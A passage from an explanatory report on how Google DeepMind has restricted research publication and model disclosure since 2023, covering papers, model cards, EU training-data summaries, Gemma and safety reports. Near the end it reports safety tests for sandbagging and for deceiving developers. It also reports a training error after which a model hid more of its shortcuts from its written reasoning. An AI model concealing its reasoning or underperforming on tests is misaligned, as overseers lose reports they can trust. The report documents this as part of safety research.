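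Fortune (2023) reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a commercial reason, saying that GPT-4 had been hard to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same. OpenAI also said it planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Google's reported rule was nominally more open than OpenAI's, because it allowed a paper to come out once the product had launched, whereas OpenAI withheld the details even after launch. OpenAI was more open about its policy, though, since it stated publicly what it was withholding and why. The GPT-4 report came out after Dean spoke, so Google cannot have been copying it. But the report made it harder for anyone inside Google to argue for a return to open publishing, since Google would have been sharing its methods with a competitor that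 no longer published its own.

### The merger

On 20 April Google announced that Brain would leave Google Research and join DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the company's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. Hassabis became head of the new unit, and Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai. Dean's first big project was a series of models that could handle several kinds of input, which became Gemini. The rest of Google Research continued under James Manyika.

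Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned publication rules in the messages to staff that the company made public. In Google's announcement, Pichai said Hassabis would lead research to power the next generation of products. He also listed the two labs' achievements, including word2vec, the Transformer and TensorFlow, all of which Brain had made freely available. Hassabis promised faster work, simpler decisions and a new scientific board to oversee the unit's research, according to Google DeepMind (2023).

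The merger therefore split the division that had heard Dean's announcement two months earlier. It is unknown whether his rule still applied to Brain's researchers in the new unit. Carlini blamed DeepMind's leadership, not Dean, for the restrictions he later faced.

The merger also changed who chose the research. In the interview with Patel, Shazeer recalled that everyone at Brain had received one credit for computing time, and that people could pool their credits to back a project they liked. He said Gemini had been run mostly from the top. This brought more collaboration and less duplicated work, but researchers had less reason to admit that an idea was failing. It probably affected publishing too, since researchers assigned to improve Gemini work on what Google most wants to protect, instead of choosing projects that would make good papers.

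### The case against secrecy, from inside Google

On the day the Post's article appeared, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued for more openness. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, identified the engineer as Luke Sernau and wrote that the memo had circulated inside the company in early April. Sernau thought that in AI, neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, which is Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away from a profitable business.

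Patel and Ahmad (2023), who published the text for SemiAnalysis in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, stressed that it was one employee's opinion and said they disagreed with it.

Sernau built his case on LLaMA, a language model from Meta whose weights leaked in early March 2023. Within weeks, outsiders had adapted it to follow instructions and run on a laptop. Much of this relied on a shortcut called LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the numbers in a model's large tables of weights. LoRA leaves each table *W* as it is and adds a correction made by multiplying two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*:

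*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer to train. Sernau wrote that the reduction could reach a factor of several thousand. He listed models that had cost $100 or $300 to adapt, and complained that Google was struggling to do the same things with $10 million and 540 billion weights.

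He concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good. He argued that Google should publish the weights of some small models and let outsiders improve them, and that it would gain from this much as it had from giving away the Chrome browser and the Android phone system.

His comparison makes the free models look better than they were. Most of those he listed started from LLaMA, which Meta had paid to train, and one was trained on conversations that people had copied from ChatGPT. It had become cheap to adapt a good model, but not to build one from scratch. The evidence on quality was also weak, and Sernau himself called the method behind one favourable comparison "suspect".

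His argument about staff is more relevant to Dean's rule, although he did not mention the rule. He said that Google researchers were regularly leaving for other companies, so Google should assume that those companies knew everything it knew. "Until we stem that tide," he wrote, "secrecy is a moot point." Lee had made a similar point about people who quit.

Sernau overstates how much job changes spread ideas. A researcher who changes jobs takes what they know to one company, while a paper gives it to every company at once, usually in more detail than anyone remembers. Delaying a paper by a few months can still help against competitors who have not hired someone who knows the work. Albergotti found that people at the top AI labs often repeat Sernau's view, but that Hassabis does not share it. He thinks the retreat from open research has slowed the field, which would make little sense if job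 changes spread every idea anyway.

Secrecy may also drive away the researchers Google depends on. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the research firm Zeki showing that Google DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from about twelve. A quarter of those who had left in the past year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers noted that the decline coincided with tighter publication rules, which may have made the lab less attractive to people who care about research. Carlini's departure fits that explanation, but several other employees said publicly that they had resigned over a deal with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). That August, Dean announced that he was leaving to found a start-up with three other senior Google researchers.

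## Has Google shared less since 2023?

Google now discloses much less about how it builds its strongest models than it did in 2022, and it reportedly delays some research papers. Over the same period, it has released many smaller models that anyone can download and has begun to publish far more about its safety tests.

### What the model reports leave out

The change is easiest to check in the documents Google publishes about its main language models. Google counts training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

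| Model | Date | Number of weights | Training text | Hardware | Weights released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion tokens | 6,144 TPU v4 chips | No |
| PaLM 2 | May 2023 | Not given | Not given | TPU v4, no total | No |
| Gemini 1 | December 2023 | Only for the two smallest versions: 1.8 and 3.25 billion | Not given | TPU v4 and v5e, no total | No |
| Gemini 2.5 | June 2025 | Not given | Not given | TPU v5p, in several groups of 8,960 | No |
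| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Not given | More than 10 trillion tokens, disclosed later under EU law | TPUs | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon (safety report) | October 2026 | Not its subject | Not its subject | Not its subject | No |

Google stopped giving the size of its largest model with the PaLM 2 report. The report came out three months after Dean's reported instruction to hold papers back, and two months after OpenAI left the same information out of its GPT-4 report. Google had not released PaLM's weights either, so the last column of the table stays the same.

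Google still shares a good deal of engineering. *Gemini* (2023) describes how Google kept spare copies of the model in the memory of other machines so that training could restart quickly after a breakdown. The share of time spent on useful work rose from 85% to 97%. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures were interrupting training several times an hour, but that the system now carried on with the remaining chips, losing tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. The few other companies that train models on this scale are Google's main competitors, so Google still publishes some work that its competitors could use.

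The Gemini 2.5 report gives few details about what makes the models good. The Gemini Team credits "algorithmic changes" in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, but doesn't describe the changes. It also mentions new ways of filtering the training data without explaining them. Gemini 2.5 is a sparse mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of the network's parts. Google didn't disclose the model's total number of weights or the much smaller number it uses for any one token.

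Google sometimes publishes an idea without the setting that makes it work. The smaller Gemini 2.5 models learn by distillation, which means they copy a larger "teacher" model. The teacher supplies a probability for every token that might come next, which is more informative than the actual next token alone. Storing all those probabilities would take a very large amount of space, so Google stores only *k* of them at each position. This still multiplies the storage by *k*. The team writes that the better quality justifies the extra storage, but does not give the value of *k*.

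Some of the newer documents give even less detail. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has little on hardware beyond a general explanation of what TPUs are good for. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the card for a smaller model from August 2026, refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash for all information on design, data and hardware.

### What outsiders can no longer work out

PaLM's figures let anyone estimate how much computing Google had used to train it. The usual rule of thumb for a Transformer is

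*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. For PaLM this gives 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, so PaLM was at about a quarter of that level. For a Gemini model, outsiders have to guess both *N* and *D*.

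Secrecy about training data also makes test scores harder to trust, as Google's own researchers showed in 2023. HellaSwag is a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. The Gemini Team gave its largest model a hundred extra training steps on web text that matched the test's training set, and the model then scored 96.0%, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4. The team concluded that training data can sway such results, so it published only a HellaSwag score from which it had tried to remove this effect. Nobody outside Google can repeat that check without knowing what was in the data.

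The EU's AI Act has forced Google to disclose a little more. Since August 2025 it has required companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train each new general-purpose model. Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November with only a very brief description of its training data, which Open Future criticized in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is dated 2 July 2026, a month before the EU could start enforcing the rule.

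The official form has three size ranges for training text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Google chose the largest, according to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset compiled from these summaries. That range has no upper limit, so it is much less precise than the single figure Google gave for PaLM. In the section for listing large public datasets, Google named none and wrote that its data came from sectors such as education, government, law and research. It gave almost the same answer about the websites it had crawled most. It did confirm that it trains on users' chats with the Gemini app, subject to its privacy policy and to consent where the law requires it.

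Google is not unusual in this. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave most of the 39 such summaries it found from AI companies a C for transparency, and reported that no company had listed the websites it crawled. It also criticised Google for using one document to cover a whole family of models, even where it had trained them differently. Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries. Without a list of websites, a newspaper can't tell from Google's summary whether Gemini was trained on its articles, but it can tell Google not to use them in future. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI companies item by item, gives Google the point for naming its crawlers and explaining how publishers can opt out.

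### The six-month embargo

The best evidence on whether Google is holding back research papers is a Financial Times story from April 2025, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the story's opening. The lab had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people said that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said they could not imagine the lab publishing the Transformer paper now.

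Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share papers with ideas that competitors could exploit and papers that made Gemini look worse than other models. The newspaper also reported that the lab had blocked a paper that compared Gemini unfavourably with its rivals, and another, about weaknesses in ChatGPT, that might have looked like an attack on OpenAI. Google DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research, and that it was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish. It did not dispute the embargo in its reply.

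The Financial Times' reporting is stronger evidence than exists for the February 2023 meeting. It also fits what Dean had told the Dwarkesh Podcast two months earlier about delaying some papers, since an embargo is one way to delay them. Dean was talking about protecting valuable techniques, but the newspaper's sources described a second motive, protecting Gemini's reputation. That motive is harder to defend, because a finding that Gemini is less safe than another model gives competitors nothing to copy, and customers and regulators would want to know about it.

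A paper about one generation of models could still be under a six-month embargo when Google releases the next. Google published its full report on Gemini 2.5 in June 2025 and released Gemini 3 Pro five months later, in November.

The extent of the damage depends on what counts as strategic. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, said it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily under the new rules. That may be too pessimistic. The embargo reportedly covers generative AI, where Google competes with OpenAI, and releasing a tool for biologists would do little to help a rival build a chatbot. The extra approvals could still slow work in other fields.

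### Why paper counts don't settle it

Google's researchers still publish a great deal. Google (2025) counted more than 300 papers on AI responsibility and safety alone. Tracking how many Google papers the big conferences accept each year would reveal little about what the company holds back.

Google can publish more papers while also withholding more. Suppose its researchers write 800 papers one year and the company releases 700. The next year, after hiring more people, they write 1,000 and it releases 750. Google has published 50 more papers than the year before, but the number withheld has risen from 100 to 250. Outsiders can't calculate the number withheld because only Google knows how many papers its researchers wrote.

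An embargo is even harder to see in the totals, because it lowers the yearly count only temporarily. If researchers finish 50 strategic papers every month and Google starts to hold each one for six months, none come out for the first six months. After that, 50 come out every month again, each six months late.

Counting papers also gives each one equal weight. If Google published 500 papers a year and withheld one as important as the Transformer paper, its total would barely change.

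### Gemma

Google has become more willing to share the weights of small models. In February 2024 it launched Gemma, a family of open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 15 Gemma releases up to October 2026, including versions for writing code, handling images and searching text by meaning. The main release of 2026, Gemma 4, came out in April in five sizes, the largest with 31 billion weights. Releasing small models this way is close to what Luke Sernau urged in his leaked 2023 memo.

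A university group can run Google's Gemma models on modest hardware, examine their internals and retrain them, none of which it can do with Gemini. Developers outside Google also benefit indirectly from Gemini 3, a more capable model that Google used to generate some of Gemma 4's training data.

But Google still holds back more than it did in 2019, when it released T5, then among the largest language models in the world. Gemma's largest model has about a seventeenth as many weights as PaLM had in 2022, and Google doesn't release its best models. It also doesn't say exactly what it trained Gemma on, so outsiders can study and adapt the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. The AI Accountability Lab gave the Gemma 4 data summary two C grades and found that it hardly differed from the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

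### Safety reports, late in 2025 and long in 2026

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, at first as an experimental version. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that it still had no model card, the short document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had signed up to a G7 code that calls for public reports on what advanced AI systems can and cannot do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had also promised to be open about its risk assessments and their results, though the pledge allowed it to withhold commercial secrets. A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". The company did not answer when asked whether any government had tested it.

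Google published a six-page model card later in April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and saw it as a sign of a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency as companies rushed their models to market. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller technical report once the final version of the model was ready.

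The full report, *Gemini 2.5*, is dated 17 June, twelve weeks after the launch. In it, Google reported testing whether the model could help people make weapons of mass destruction, attack computers or speed up AI research, and whether it might deceive its developers. Some of these abilities had grown significantly, but none had reached the levels that Google's safety rules define as critical.

Google did eventually publish, so whether it broke its promises depends on whether a report counts as disclosure if it comes weeks after people have started using the model. Either way, the delay kept outside experts from pointing out any important test Google had skipped or result it had misread. Competition is a poor excuse for the delay, because a rival learns little about building a better model from the results of a weapons test. Bankston's explanation, that companies were in too much of a hurry,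 is more plausible.

Google did much better with Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers the risks that people will misuse the model to build weapons, break into computers or manipulate others, and that humans will lose control of it. It includes tests by outside groups, and Google also looked into whether the model could recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it. The report gives critics far more to examine than six pages did, though even a long report can leave out something important.

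Google also disclosed a mistake. Models like Argon write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally penalised shortcuts in this written reasoning during one training run. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, partly because it had stopped mentioning those it took. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had become more honest.

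Other developers can use this result to avoid the same error, but it does not help them build a stronger product. Nick Bostrom thought companies could share this sort of finding with little danger. The result also counts against the idea that Google now suppresses everything unflattering about Gemini, though Google chose which of its mistakes to describe.

### New leaders and a dispute over criticism

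The two people most closely associated with Google's publication rules gave up their posts on the same day in August 2026. Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman, and Dean announced he was leaving Google. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and now reports directly to Sundar Pichai. Three of the lab's engineers told Nolan that it was losing some of its independence from Google (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). A Google spokesperson replied that the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

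Google has announced no new rule on papers since then. Its position that summer was similar to when Dean reportedly told staff to put products first. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates, and Nolan described Google as playing catch-up for the second time in four years. That pressure gives the new leadership a reason to keep the limits, but there is no direct evidence of what it has decided.

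In November a separate argument broke out over what employees may say about the company. Many staff at the London lab had signed contracts with a non-disparagement clause that forbids them to criticise Google and, as written, lasts for life. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that dozens of these employees had joined an internal discussion about the clause. One said the public deserved to know about the possible harms of AI and often learned of them only from people inside the companies. Another thought the clause was meant to intimidate people, even if Google could not enforce it.

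The clause limits what people may say about Google in any setting, including after they have left, while publication review determines which research Google releases under its own name. A researcher could have every paper approved and still be afraid to give an interview. But both restrictions can apply when a researcher finds a problem with Gemini. Reviewers may hold back the paper, and the clause may discourage the researcher from talking about it.

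Google says that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and that it has already changed the contracts of new hires. Researchers who signed the old contracts want Google to change theirs too.
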